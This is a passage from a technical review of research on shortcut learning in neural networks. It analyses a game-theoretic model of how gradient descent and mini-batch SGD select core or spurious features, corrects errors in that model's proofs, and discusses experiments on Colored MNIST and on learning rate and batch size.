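$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1+gw_2-w_1&-g(1+gw_2-w_1)\\ g(1-w_2-gw_1)&1-w_2-gw_1\end{pmatrix}.$$

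The rows show the strategy one example follows (core on top, shortcut on the bottom), and the columns show the strategy the other examples follow (core on the left, shortcut on the right).

Suppose the network has mostly trained the shortcut so far, with *w*₁ = 0.02 and *w*₂ = 0.4, and take *g* = 0.5 for illustration. The output is −0.18 on a core example and 0.41 on a shortcut example, so the remaining errors are 1.18 and 0.59:

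| Example's own strategy | Others train the core subnetwork | Others train the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.18 | −0.59 |
| Shortcut | 0.295 | 0.59 |

This game has the same structure as the cooperation game. Each strategy is the better reply to itself, so "all core" and "all shortcut" are both equilibria. "All core" is payoff-dominant because its payoff is 1.18, compared with 0.59 for "all shortcut". But the shortcut strategy is risk-dominant because its average payoff against an even mix of the two strategies is about 0.44, compared with 0.295 for the core strategy.

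The core strategy has the higher payoff here only because its examples have more error left to remove. Training the shortcut has pushed their outputs below zero, further from the label than at the start. Nothing in the payoff measures whether a feature will still predict the label on other data. If the network had trained the core feature first, with *w*₁ = 0.4 and *w*₂ = 0.02, the two equilibrium payoffs would be 0.61 for core and 0.78 for shortcut, and the shortcut strategy would be payoff-dominant. In general, the core strategy is payoff-dominant if

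$$(1+g)w_2>(1-g)w_1.$$

The model thus relies on the network's early preference for the shortcut, which gives the core strategy its higher payoff.

### What happens under full-batch training

The composition of the population determines how much each step trains the two subnetworks. Let α be the share of the training signal that comes from core examples. The average payoffs under GD are

$$\pi_{\text{core}}=\alpha a+(1-\alpha)b,\qquad \pi_{\text{shortcut}}=\alpha c+(1-\alpha)d.$$

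In the numerical example, the core strategy has the higher payoff only if α is above 1.18/2.065, or about 57%. As in the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, more examples then adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, and each example switches strategy by mistake with a small probability ε.

Li and colleagues attribute these mistakes to noise in the data. If the network fails to fit the incidental details of an example, that example may switch strategy. They also relate the mistakes to an optimiser's ability to escape saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall. But full-batch GD makes no random draws after setting the initial weights, so it has no direct counterpart to independent mistakes at every step.

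Their Theorem 11 gives conditions, discussed below, under which the long-run probability that every example follows the shortcut strategy tends to one as mistakes become rare, whatever the starting point. This follows from counting mistakes, as in the cooperation game. With 1,000 players and the payoffs above, leaving "all shortcut" takes 572 simultaneous switches, because the core share has to exceed 57%. Leaving "all core" takes 429. The shortcut state is harder to leave, so it is the stochastically stable one.

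In the economists' game the payoffs are fixed, whereas here they change as *w*₁ and *w*₂ grow. The threshold moves with them, but the theorem's conditions keep it above one half at every step. "All shortcut" therefore remains the harder state to leave, because leaving it always takes more than half of the examples and leaving "all core" never does.

### How random batches change the outcome

For SGD, the model divides the *N* examples at random into batches of *B* in each pass through the data. If a batch has *k* core examples, the payoffs in it are

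$$\frac{ka+(B-k)b}{B}\quad\text{for core},\qquad \frac{kc+(B-k)d}{B}\quad\text{for shortcut}.$$

The core strategy's payoff for the whole pass is its average payoff over all batches that contain at least one core example. The shortcut strategy's payoff is calculated the same way, using batches that contain at least one shortcut example. A batch counts equally in the core average whether it has one core example or ten. Li and colleagues also assume that *w*₁ and *w*₂ change so little during one pass that every batch has the same payoff matrix.

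Suppose 1,000 examples are split into batches of ten, and ten of the examples have switched to the core strategy by mistake. If they all land in different batches, each meets nine shortcut examples and earns 0.118 − 0.531 = −0.413, so the core strategy becomes less common. If all ten land in the same batch, each earns 1.18, twice what a shortcut example earns, and more examples adopt the core strategy. This chance grouping plays the same role as the meeting between two cooperators in the random-matching game.

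One lucky pass is not always enough, because the core strategy has to keep growing. Suppose the core examples occupy *m* batches, packed as tightly as possible. All but one of these batches are then purely core and earn *a*, and the last earns more than *b*. The average is at least

$$a-\frac{a-b}{m},$$

while the shortcut strategy can never average more than *d*. The core strategy therefore does at least as well once *m* reaches (*a* − *b*)/(*a* − *d*), which is 1.77/0.59 = 3 in the example. Three batches' worth of switches, or 30 examples, are enough to make a complete takeover possible through luck alone. (A direct count shows that 14 are enough with these payoffs.) This number does not depend on the size of the dataset.

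Leaving "all core" is much harder. If *L* examples have switched to the shortcut strategy, the core strategy's average is at least 1.18 − 0.00177*L*. It reaches this minimum when every batch contains at least one core example, because then no batch is left out of the average. In such batches, the shortcut strategy earns at most 0.5605, which happens when each of its examples shares a batch with eight other shortcut examples and one core example. The core strategy therefore earns more in every possible draw unless *L* is above 350.

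| Training method | Switches needed to leave "all shortcut" | Switches needed to leave "all core" | State selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 572 | 429 | All shortcut |
| SGD, batches of ten | at most 30 | at least 351 | All core |

With a million examples and the same batch size, leaving "all shortcut" would still take at most 30 switches, while leaving "all core" would take about 350,000. In general, if the core strategy is payoff-dominant at every step and the dataset is large enough, the probability that all examples follow the core strategy tends to one as mistakes become rare (Theorem 12).

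The paper's formula for "large enough" gives 60 examples in this case, but its proof contains an inequality that points the wrong way. With 60 examples, half of each kind and five of each in every batch, the core strategy earns 0.295 and the shortcut strategy about 0.44, although the proof requires core to earn more in every draw. A corrected version of the argument requires more than

$$B\left(\frac{a-b}{a-d}\right)^2$$

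examples, apart from rounding, which is 90 here. With batches of 128 it would be 1,152, which is still small for an image dataset.

The required dataset can be much larger when the payoffs are close together. If both subnetworks have had the same small amount of training, *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0.02, the core strategy's payoff is only slightly higher, at 0.99 against 0.97. With *g* = 0.5, the corrected argument then requires about 55,000 examples for batches of ten and about 700,000 for batches of 128. The proof guarantees the result at these sizes, but the result may also hold for smaller datasets. The proof gives little assurance about the start of training unless the shortcut already has a clear lead.

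The theorem is also based only on the number of mistakes, and does not account for how unlikely the required batches are. The chance that ten given examples all land in the same batch of ten, out of 1,000 examples, is about 4 in 10²². As the mistake rate ε goes to zero, even this eventually becomes more likely than the hundreds of simultaneous mistakes needed to leave "all core". At any fixed mistake rate, the result can be different, as it is in the large populations that Miękisz studied.

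In a typical random split of a large dataset into batches of ten, the core strategy has the higher payoff when core examples make up more than about 57% of the data, the same threshold as under GD. Only very small batches lower this threshold much, to about 39% for batches of two. For batches of the usual size, the difference between Theorems 11 and 12 therefore comes almost entirely from extremely unlikely splits.

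### When full-batch training also selects the core feature

Whether GD selects the shortcut depends strongly on the interference *g*. If *g* is 0.2 instead of 0.5 and the accumulated training is unchanged, the payoffs are

| Example's own strategy | Others train the core subnetwork | Others train the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.06 | −0.212 |
| Shortcut | 0.119 | 0.596 |

The core strategy now earns more once α exceeds about 46%. With 1,000 players, leaving "all shortcut" takes 463 switches and leaving "all core" takes 538, so GD selects the core strategy too. For these values of *w*₁ and *w*₂, the outcome changes at *g* ≈ 0.30. Li and colleagues note that less interference could make the core strategy risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, and suggest that this could explain methods that separate the features in a network, but they leave a detailed analysis of *g* to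 future work.

Rearranging the payoffs gives the exact condition for the shortcut strategy to be risk-dominant:

$$(1-g^2)(w_2-w_1)<2g(1-w_1-w_2).$$

Theorem 11 guarantees this by requiring *w*₁ + *w*₂ to be at most 1 − β, for some positive β, and by limiting the difference between *w*₁ and *w*₂. As printed, the theorem requires

$$w_1-w_2\le\frac{2g\beta}{1-g^2},$$

but the proof needs the same limit on *w*₂ − *w*₁. This is more than a matter of notation, because the example with *g* = 0.2 satisfies the printed condition and GD nevertheless selects the core strategy. There *w*₁ − *w*₂ is −0.38, which is below any positive limit. With the difference taken the other way round, it is 0.38, and the limit is 0.24 for the largest β that the weights allow, so the corrected theorem does not apply.

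Under the corrected condition, GD selects the shortcut strategy only while the shortcut's lead is moderate. With *g* = 0.5 and *w*₁ still at 0.02, GD favours the shortcut until *w*₂ reaches about 0.57, when the output on a shortcut example would be only 0.58 against a target of 1. Beyond that point, the shortcut examples have so little error left to remove that the core strategy becomes risk-dominant too. Theorem 11 also covers only training that stops or stalls before the network fits its data exactly, because its conditions keep the magnitude of every output at least β below that of its target.

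A less visible assumption concerns the effect of one group of examples on the other. By definition, an update from shortcut examples moves the weights along *gV*₁ + *V*₂. In calculating payoffs, however, the model treats that update as if it moved them along *V*₂ alone, and likewise treats an update from core examples as if it moved them along *V*₁ alone. If we use the full updates, the payoffs between the two groups disappear. The strategies are orthogonal, so to first order a step from one group leaves the other group's outputs unchanged:

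| Example's own strategy | Others follow the core strategy | Others follow the shortcut strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.475 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 0.7375 |

The core strategy now has a higher payoff when α is above one third, so GD selects it. In games like this, where each strategy has zero payoff against the other, the payoff-dominant strategy is also risk-dominant. GD and SGD would then select the same strategy, at least under the conditions of Theorem 12.

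Li and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out this part of the update. They argue that the connections between the subnetworks prevent it from contributing to the immediate fall in loss, and point to evidence that hidden layers contain information that a network doesn't directly use for its task. That evidence allows for the omission but doesn't show that the omitted effect is zero, and the contrast between the two training methods depends on the omission.

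The result also depends on which strategy works against the other's subnetwork. Before training, when *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both zero, the core strategy needs a share of (1 + *g*)/2 to earn more than the shortcut strategy, which is 75% for *g* = 0.5. This disadvantage comes entirely from assuming that the core strategy works against the shortcut subnetwork while the shortcut strategy helps the core subnetwork. Two strategies of this form can be orthogonal only if one works against the other's subnetwork, but it could equally be the shortcut strategy that does so. The initial threshold would then be 25%, and GD would favour the core feature from the start.

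### Counting examples or counting gradients

Li and colleagues weight each example in the model's population by the size of its loss gradient with respect to the output, so α measures a share of the training signal rather than a share of the examples. They treat α*N* as the "effective number" of core examples and apply mistakes and batches to this number. They note that this makes the correspondence to real mini-batches inexact, but consider it a reasonable approximation.

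For GD, the distinction can reverse the result. With squared error, the size of the gradient equals the remaining error, which is 1.18 for a core example and 0.59 for a shortcut example when *g* = 0.5. Each core example therefore counts twice as much as a shortcut example. If a share *x* of the actual examples follow the core strategy, then

$$\alpha=\frac{2x}{1+x}.$$

The threshold of 57% for α corresponds to an *x* of only 40%. If each actual training example makes mistakes independently, as the model's explanation of mistakes suggests, about 400 of 1,000 must switch to leave "all shortcut", and about 600 must switch to leave "all core". Because "all core" takes more mistakes to leave, GD would select the core strategy, even though this case is meant to illustrate its preference for the shortcut.

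The calculation also assumes that every example has the same probability of switching by mistake. In the model, mistakes occur when the network fails to fit incidental details. The shortcut strategy depends more heavily on these details, so mistakes might be more common when most examples follow the shortcut. With the original counts of 572 and 429 switches, GD would select the core strategy if the mistake rate were 1% in the shortcut state and less than about 0.2% in the core state. Li and colleagues do not estimate these rates.

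### Limits of the mini-batch result

Theorem 12 has fewer conditions, but it requires the core strategy to be payoff-dominant at every step. With *g* = 0.5, this condition fails once the core subnetwork has had three times as much training as the shortcut subnetwork. With *g* = 0.2, it fails at one and a half times as much. Beyond that point, the core examples have less error remaining than the shortcut examples, and in a large enough dataset the same argument about lucky batches would select the shortcut strategy. The theorem therefore describes SGD moving a network away from a shortcut it has already learned, but does not imply that the network will go on to rely on the core feature alone.

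Proofs for other models don't settle whether the effect is general. Mirzaie et al. (2026) prove in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* that SGD suppresses reliance on shortcuts in linear models. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that SGD learns the shortcut first in the XOR task, but with batches large enough to make gradient noise small.

Li and colleagues point out two practical obstacles to the outcome that Theorem 12 predicts. First, the network can reduce the loss on core examples by fitting their incidental details, which shrinks the core strategy's payoff advantage before the network fully learns the core feature. Second, once the shortcut subnetwork has been trained heavily, later steps may be unable to undo that training. The theorem describes only which strategy the examples follow, so even if most of them eventually follow the core strategy, the shift may come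 too late to change what the network has learned.

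## What the game model shows about noise, and how well it is supported

Theorems 11 and 12 describe which strategy the examples follow, not how strongly the trained network relies on each feature. Li and colleagues therefore add equations for the training of the two subnetworks, with separate terms for data noise and mini-batch noise. Their Theorem 13 states that data noise strengthens the shortcut and mini-batch noise weakens it. Both halves contain errors, and the condition in the second half is reversed.

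### The continuous version

As before, α is the share of examples that follow the core strategy, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the accumulated training of the core and shortcut subnetworks, and *g* is the interference between them. Write *r*_c = 1 + *gw*₂ − *w*₁ for the remaining error on a core example and *r*_s = 1 − *w*₂ − *gw*₁ for that on a shortcut example. The equations are

$$d\alpha=(\pi_{\text{core}}-\pi_{\text{shortcut}})\,dt+\sigma\,d\xi_t,$$

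$$dw_1=e^{-\tau t}\left[\alpha r_c+(1-\alpha)g\,r_s\right]dt,$$

$$dw_2=e^{-\tau t}\left[(1-\alpha)r_s-\alpha g\,r_c\right]dt.$$

The core share grows when the core strategy has the higher payoff, and a continuous random walk ξ also moves it up and down. If the share reaches 0 or 1, it bounces back. The strength of the random walk, σ, represents optimisation noise, which is the randomness from grouping examples into batches, and τ represents data noise. Li and colleagues reason that a network memorises more noise as it trains, which dilutes the signal from the real features, so both subnetworks train more slowly over time.

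The simulations started from *w*₁ = 0.02 and *w*₂ = 0.4, to represent a network that has learned the shortcut first. With σ = 0.4 and τ = 0.3, the core subnetwork eventually overtook the shortcut subnetwork. With τ = 0.8, it kept growing but stayed behind. Further simulations kept τ at 0.3 and varied the optimisation noise, σ. At σ = 0.1, the core share quickly fell towards zero, while at σ = 0.4 the core strategy gradually took over and the network began to unlearn the shortcut.

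### What data noise does in the equations

For a fixed core share, τ determines only how much training takes place. The factor *e*^−τt adds up to 1/τ over all time, so raising τ from 0.3 to 0.8 has the same effect as stopping after 1.25 units of training instead of 3.33. The equations do not represent memorisation itself.

The two errors then have a simple solution. Substituting the training equations into the definitions of *r*_c and *r*_s gives final values of

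$$r_c(0)\,e^{-\alpha(1+g^2)/\tau}\quad\text{and}\quad r_s(0)\,e^{-(1-\alpha)(1+g^2)/\tau}.$$

With unlimited training both errors go to zero, and the weights approach

$$w_1=\frac{1+g}{1+g^2},\qquad w_2=\frac{1-g}{1+g^2}.$$

For *g* = 0.5 these are 1.2 and 0.4, so the core subnetwork ends up three times as strong as the shortcut subnetwork for any fixed core share between 0 and 1. This follows from the assumption that the shortcut strategy helps the core subnetwork while the core strategy works against the shortcut subnetwork. The core feature's dominance after enough training is therefore close to an assumption of the model.

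The first half of Theorem 13 states that, for a fixed core share, the shortcut's final lead *w*₂ − *w*₁ does not fall as τ rises, once τ is above some value. It requires *w*₂ to start at (1 − *g*)/(1 + *g*²) or higher, which the simulations' value of 0.4 satisfies only if *g* is at least 0.5. The proof drops a minus sign when it differentiates with respect to τ, and the claim fails when few examples follow the core strategy. For *g* = 0.5 and the same starting weights, the shortcut's final lead is:

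| Core share | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.19 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The shortcut's lead starts at 0.38. When 20% of examples follow the core strategy, data noise helps the shortcut, consistent with the theorem, and the change of sign between τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.8 matches the simulations. When only 1% of examples follow the core strategy, further training mostly strengthens the shortcut, so stopping training early limits its lead. In this example, the claim that data noise helps the shortcut fails for any core share below one seventh, and in the simulation with σ = 0.1 the core share approaches zero.

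The solution also exposes an inconsistency in how the model treats the effect of shortcut examples on core examples. Shortcut examples have no effect on *r*_c here, because the training equations use the full update from each group and the two strategies are orthogonal. But the equation for α uses payoffs that leave out part of the update, and in those payoffs a step from shortcut examples makes core examples worse.

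### Whether optimisation noise favours the core feature

The second half of Theorem 13 states that more optimisation noise lowers the shortcut's expected final lead if

$$(1+g)\,r_s<(1-g)\,r_c$$

throughout training. The proof holds the weights fixed and works out the long-run distribution of the core share. Written out, the difference in payoffs is

$$b(\alpha)=\left[(1+g)r_c+(1-g)r_s\right]\alpha-(g\,r_c+r_s).$$

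The long-run probability density is proportional to exp(2*G*(α)/σ²), where *G*(α) is the integral of *b* from 0 to α. The core share therefore spends most of its time where *G* is high. *G* is zero at the all-shortcut end, and at the all-core end it is

$$G(1)=\frac{(1+g)r_c+(1-g)r_s}{2}-(g\,r_c+r_s)=\frac{(1-g)r_c-(1+g)r_s}{2}.$$

This quantity is positive under the theorem's condition but is given as negative in the proof. The proof works only if it is negative, because only then does the core share stay mostly near the shortcut end, where noise can raise it. As printed, the condition means that the core strategy is risk-dominant, in which case noise lowers the average core share.

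What holds in general is that noise moves the average towards one half. Compare two core shares at the same distance *x* on either side of one half. The long-run density on the core side is exp(4*G*(1)*x*/σ²) times the density on the shortcut side. If *G*(1) is positive, the core side is always more likely, but raising σ brings the ratio closer to one. It also moves probability from the two ends towards the middle. Both changes bring the average closer to one half, and the same argument applies in reverse if *G*(1) is negative. At the simulations' starting weights, the long-run averages are:

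| Interference *g* | Risk-dominant strategy | Core share, σ = 0.1 | Core share, σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Shortcut | 0.4% | 24% |
| 0.2 | Core | 99.5% | 62% |

Optimisation noise thus helps whichever strategy is losing. Reversing the inequality repairs this step of the proof, but the repaired theorem covers only training in which the shortcut strategy stays risk-dominant to the end. Even then, with the weights held fixed, noise can't raise the average core share above one half. The continuous version therefore has no counterpart to Theorem 12, in which random batches make every example follow the core strategy. (The proof also treats the weights as if they followed the same path at both noise levels, and assumes that the core share reaches its long-run distribution at once.)

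The core strategy did take over in the simulations at σ = 0.4, but a better explanation is that noise shortens the time a population takes to leave the all-shortcut state once training has made that state the weaker one. Suppose *g* = 0.5 and almost every example follows the shortcut strategy. Training then shrinks *r*_s from 0.59 towards zero and leaves *r*_c near 1.18, and the core strategy becomes risk-dominant once *r*_s falls below 0.39. By the end of training with τ = 0.3, *r*_s is about 0.01. At those weights, an all-shortcut population takes about four units of time on average to reach the all-core state if σ is 0.4, and more than 100 million if σ is 0.1. With unlimited time, the population with less noise would end up with the higher core share.

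Mini-batches also seem unlikely to produce noise of this kind. In the discrete model, each strategy's payoff is an average over batches, and the numbers of core examples in the batches add up to the same total in every pass through the data. If every batch contains at least one example of each kind, the averages equal the full-batch payoffs exactly, so splitting the data into batches adds no noise. With 60,000 examples, batches of 128 and a core share of 10%, this happens in more than 99.9% of passes. The split matters only when one strategy is rare but still present. The continuous version nevertheless keeps σ constant everywhere, and Li and colleagues don't derive its size from the batch size.

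### Defining a shortcut by comparing pairs

Li and colleagues define a shortcut by how a classifier treats pairs of examples. In Colored MNIST, the score for colour uses all pairs of images that differ in colour but belong to the same digit class. It is the share of these pairs in which the classifier gives both images the same output, minus the share in which both images have the same label. The score for the digit uses the same formula on pairs that differ in digit class but have the same colour. Colour is a shortcut relative to the digit if its score is lower.

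A classifier that uses only colour gives different outputs for the two members of every pair of the first kind, although their labels match, so colour scores −1. It gives the same output for both members of every pair of the second kind, although their labels differ, so the digit scores +1. For a classifier that identifies every digit correctly, colour and the digit both score 0, and colour is not a shortcut.

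The definition therefore depends on what the classifier has learned as well as on the data, which is useful because a classifier does not always rely on a correlation in its training data. Hongmin Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, makes the related point that training correlation, learned use of a shortcut and failure at test time need not occur together. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* proposed a formal definition in 2024, before the pairwise definition.

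Theorem 4 states that a core feature is never a shortcut relative to any other feature. This holds because two examples have the same label exactly when they share the core feature. Among pairs that differ in the core feature, the classifier can't give the same output to fewer pairs than have the same label, since none do, so the core feature's score is at least zero. Among pairs that share the core feature, the classifier can't give the same output to more pairs than have the same label, since all do, so the other feature's score is at most zero.

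Theorem 5 states that a classifier whose accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1 always has some shortcut relative to the core feature. The proof uses the classifier's own output as the shortcut, so the theorem is not a general explanation of why networks make mistakes. Two examples share this feature exactly when the classifier gives them the same answer. The feature need not correspond to a colour, a background or anything else a person could recognise, or appear in any other classifier. A network that makes scattered errors on badly written digits would also have a shortcut in this sense.

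The proof also needs an extra condition. It assumes that an accuracy between 0 and 1 guarantees pairs of both kinds, but a classifier that gives every input the same answer can be right half the time and has no pairs with different outputs.

A further result in the appendix connects the definition to ordinary practice. Suppose there are two classes of equal size, both overall and among the minority examples, and the classifier is right whenever the core feature and the shortcut agree. Half the difference between the two scores then equals the classifier's error rate on minority examples. Li and colleagues used this error rate to measure shortcut bias in their experiments. (The formula printed for the experiments gives the accuracy on those examples instead, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

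### The Colored MNIST experiments

On Colored MNIST, Li and colleagues found that shortcut bias rose as they added noise to the images and fell as they used smaller batches, which make training noisier. Theorem 13 is meant to explain this pattern.

The batch-size result could have other causes. At a fixed learning rate, reducing the batch size also strengthens the gradient penalty described by Smith and colleagues and increases the number of updates in each pass through the data. An experiment to isolate the effect of random grouping would have to hold the number of updates fixed and tune the learning rate separately for each batch size. Even then, a fall in bias would be evidence that small batches help, but not that the game model explains why.

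The cause of image noise's effect is just as hard to identify. Noise gives every image unique details, which makes it easier for a network to memorise minority examples and keep using the shortcut for the rest. Puli and colleagues found the same behaviour in a linear task that involved no game.

Li and colleagues offer another explanation in their Theorem 8, which treats the table of inner products between inputs as a few signal patterns plus a random matrix. For a pattern of strength β and noise of level ν, the squared alignment between the true pattern and the one that can be recovered from the noisy table is

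$$1-\frac{\nu^2}{\beta^2}\quad\text{if }\beta>\nu,$$

and it goes to zero otherwise as the dataset grows. If colour has strength 3 and the digit 1.2, noise of level 1 reduces the two alignments to 0.89 and 0.31. At level 1.5, colour still has 0.75 and the digit has vanished. This would explain why noise in the data hurts a weak core feature more than a strong shortcut. But the theorem adds independent noise to the entries of the table, whereas noise in the images enters the table through products of noisy images. It also assumes that a pattern's strength stays fixed as the dataset grows. A feature that accounts for a constant share of the variance, as colour does here, gets stronger with every added example.

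Li and colleagues compared GD and SGD directly by training a fully connected network on images with Gaussian noise of level 0.1. Both methods reached 100% training accuracy and zero training loss. The researchers then projected the tangent features onto their two leading components. After GD, the projection still separated the images by colour and partly mixed up the digits. After SGD with batches of 128, it separated the classes well and mixed up the colours.

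Accuracy on new images from the same distribution was 97.10% with GD and 98.06% with SGD. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence that mini-batch noise reduces shortcut bias, although they criticise earlier work on batch size for relying on this kind of test. The difference could also reflect a general improvement in accuracy. About 10% of the test images are minority examples. If every error falls on one of them, the error rates on minority examples are 29% for GD and 19% for SGD. If the errors are spread evenly over all the images, the rates are only 2.9% and 1.9%, and SGD has no special effect on the shortcut. *The Silent Helper*, a study of how SGD's implicit bias affects accuracy on under-represented groups, reports experiments that separate these two kinds of improvement.

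The same arithmetic limits how much the GD network can have relied on colour. A network that used only colour would score 90%. The GD network scored 97.10%, so it classified at least 71% of the minority test images correctly, even though its tangent features still grouped the images by colour. The leading components of the tangent features show which weight changes would affect many outputs together, but they don't directly measure which feature determines the current outputs.

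The description of this comparison gives one accuracy for each method but no learning rates, numbers of updates or results from repeated runs. If the test set had the usual 10,000 images, the gap of about one percentage point is too large to come from the choice of test images alone, but it could still come from the random starting weights or unequal amounts of training. In one pass through 60,000 training images, SGD with batches of 128 takes about 470 steps, while GD takes one.

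The comparison also doesn't test Theorem 11, because the theorem covers only training that stops before the network fully fits the data, and both networks here fitted it fully.

Another experiment tested the assumption that the subnetworks are separate. Li and colleagues trained a network with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer, froze everything before the output, and refitted the output weights once to predict the digit and once to predict the colour. They added an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and pushes most weights to zero. The refitted outputs used only four neurons, three for the digit and a different one for the colour.

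The experiment shows that separate neurons in the last layer were enough for the two tasks. It is weaker evidence that the original network used separate neurons for them. An L1 penalty tends to keep only a few neurons even when many carry the same information, and it may exclude neurons that mix both features if less mixed ones exist. The experiment also doesn't test earlier layers or measure the size of the connections between the subnetworks, which the model assumes have little effect in the long run.

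### Where the model departs from SGD

The most important gap in the evidence concerns the rule that more examples adopt whichever strategy has the higher payoff. Li and colleagues justify this rule with experiments by Baratin and colleagues (2021), which found that the gradient directions of deep networks adapt to the task during training. Those experiments support the idea that tangent features become more useful for predicting the labels, but they don't show that this change depends on how payoffs compare between two groups of examples.

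It is possible to write down how a tangent feature really changes. For a small step Δθ, the tangent feature of example *i* changes by approximately

$$\nabla^2 f(x_i)\,\Delta\theta,$$

where the first factor is the table of second derivatives of the network's output. A derivation of the game from SGD would have to show that this change moves examples towards the better-paid strategy. Li and colleagues assume the result instead. By contrast, LaBonte and Muthukumar derived their growth rates for the core feature and the shortcut from the SGD updates themselves, though only for the XOR task and with large batches.

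In a linear model the second derivatives are zero and each example's tangent feature is its input, so no example can switch strategy. Mirzaie et al. nevertheless prove that SGD suppresses reliance on shortcuts in linear models, which they attribute to an implicit regularisation that is stronger at higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes. They also report the effect in deep networks, and find that GD doesn't suppress this reliance and may increase it. These findings agree with Li and colleagues' conclusion about the two training methods, but the game's mechanism can't be the cause in the linear case.

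Another problem is that Theorem 12 relies on an infinite-time limit, whereas real training runs last for perhaps a few hundred passes. In the earlier case of 1,000 examples in batches of ten, with *g* = 0.5, suppose that every example starts with the shortcut and 1% of examples switch by mistake in each pass. The core strategy then usually has the higher payoff only if at least seven mistakes fall in the same batch. This happens about once in 200 trillion passes, and the advantage lasts for only one pass.

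Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model is too coarse to show how particular components of a network affect shortcut bias, and that it covers only supervised learning, in which every training example has a label.

They also use the model to interpret existing remedies. In the model, extra examples that break the correlation, or larger weights on hard examples, raise the effective number of core examples. Other methods expose the shortcut's failures early, which widens the payoff gap between the strategies. They note that this is risky when nobody knows the shortcut in advance, because the network must first learn more of the shortcut and may be unable to unlearn it later. But gradient starvation also predicts that larger weights on hard examples would help, because they maintain the gradient for the core feature. The success of such methods therefore doesn't favour the game model over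 simpler explanations.

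## Experiments with learning rate and batch size

Higher learning rates can greatly reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues found this on eight datasets, with gains of up to 54 percentage points in accuracy under SGD. But a higher learning rate makes each step longer and strengthens the effect of gradient noise, so these experiments can't show which of the two matters. Changing the batch size comes closer to isolating the noise, but it usually changes the number of updates as well.

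### Raising the learning rate

Two of the datasets are synthetic. In the parity dataset, the label depends on whether one group of bits contains an odd number of ones, and the shortcut is whether a smaller group does. The moon-star dataset follows the toy example of Geirhos and colleagues, and its shortcut is location. In both datasets, minority examples make up 10% of the training set.

Four more datasets have ten classes and are built from familiar images. The shortcut is the digit's colour in Colored MNIST, a second, brighter digit in Double MNIST, a digit joined to a photograph in MNIST-CIFAR, and the type of distortion in the photograph in Corrupted CIFAR-10. Minority examples make up 2.5% of the training data in the first two datasets and 10% in the other two (25% for fully connected networks). The remaining datasets are Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs of CelebA.

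Most networks trained by SGD with batches of 100 and a constant learning rate until they classified every training example correctly. In the test data for the first six datasets, the shortcut has no association with the label, so a network that used only the shortcut would score 50% with two classes and 10% with ten. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates for some of the networks:

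| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fully connected | 0.01 to 0.75 | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Moon-star | Fully connected | 0.01 to 0.75 | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
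| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.01 | 35.2% | 35.4% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. Assuming the ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST correctly classified every test image whose colour matched its label, its accuracy on the other test images rose from about 65% to 91%. The fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR barely improved, though its learning rates covered only a tenfold range.

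On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.9% to 48.2%. The researchers trained a pretrained transformer with a variant of Adam. They describe hair colour as the shortcut and gender as the core feature, the reverse of the usual task, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. They report a similar pattern on Waterbirds.

### Confident mistakes

Barsbey and colleagues propose that high learning rates help by making networks overconfident. Early in training, a network classifies by the shortcut, so it gets the majority examples right and the minority examples wrong. Large steps make its weights and outputs grow quickly. The network then becomes confidently wrong on the minority examples, which gives them a very high cross-entropy loss.

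Suppose there are two classes and the network gives an output of size *k* in the direction the shortcut indicates. The loss is log(1 + *e*^*k*) on a minority example and log(1 + *e*^−*k*) on a majority example. If *q* is the minority share and *k* is large,

$$\frac{\text{total minority loss}}{\text{total majority loss}}\approx\frac{q}{1-q}\,k\,e^{k}.$$

With 2.5% minority examples, raising *k* from 2 to 5 raises their share of the loss from 30% to 95% and their share of the gradient with respect to the outputs from 16% to 79%. The two groups contribute equally to this gradient at *k* ≈ 3.7, where the earlier logistic example settled. Large steps can overshoot this point, after which the minority examples push the network away from the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues argue that with small steps, the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the minority examples.

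They also prove that, as *k* grows, the gradient for the shortcut subnetwork becomes exponentially larger than the gradient for the core subnetwork. But they assume that the core subnetwork has already reached a stable rule, so that minority examples no longer change it. So the result describes how large updates could disrupt a shortcut, but not how the network learns the core feature.

Several observations fit this explanation. Across learning rates, test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from minority examples during training. On Colored MNIST at a learning rate of 0.1, neurons that responded mainly to the digit after about ten steps usually still did so at the end of training, while neurons that responded mainly to colour often changed. In a smaller network, single large updates sharply reduced some neurons' use of colour. The effect also comes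 early in training. On ordinary CIFAR-10, a network trained at 0.1 for 1,000 steps and then at 0.001 did almost as well as one kept at 0.1 throughout.

These results don't establish why a higher learning rate improves accuracy. Raising the learning rate changes many things at once, and anything that grows with it would also correlate with accuracy. Barsbey and colleagues presume that minority examples caused the large updates to single neurons, but they didn't remove those examples' influence to check. A stronger test would keep the learning rate high and limit the loss on confident mistakes. If the benefit remained, something other than large losses on those mistakes would have to explain it.

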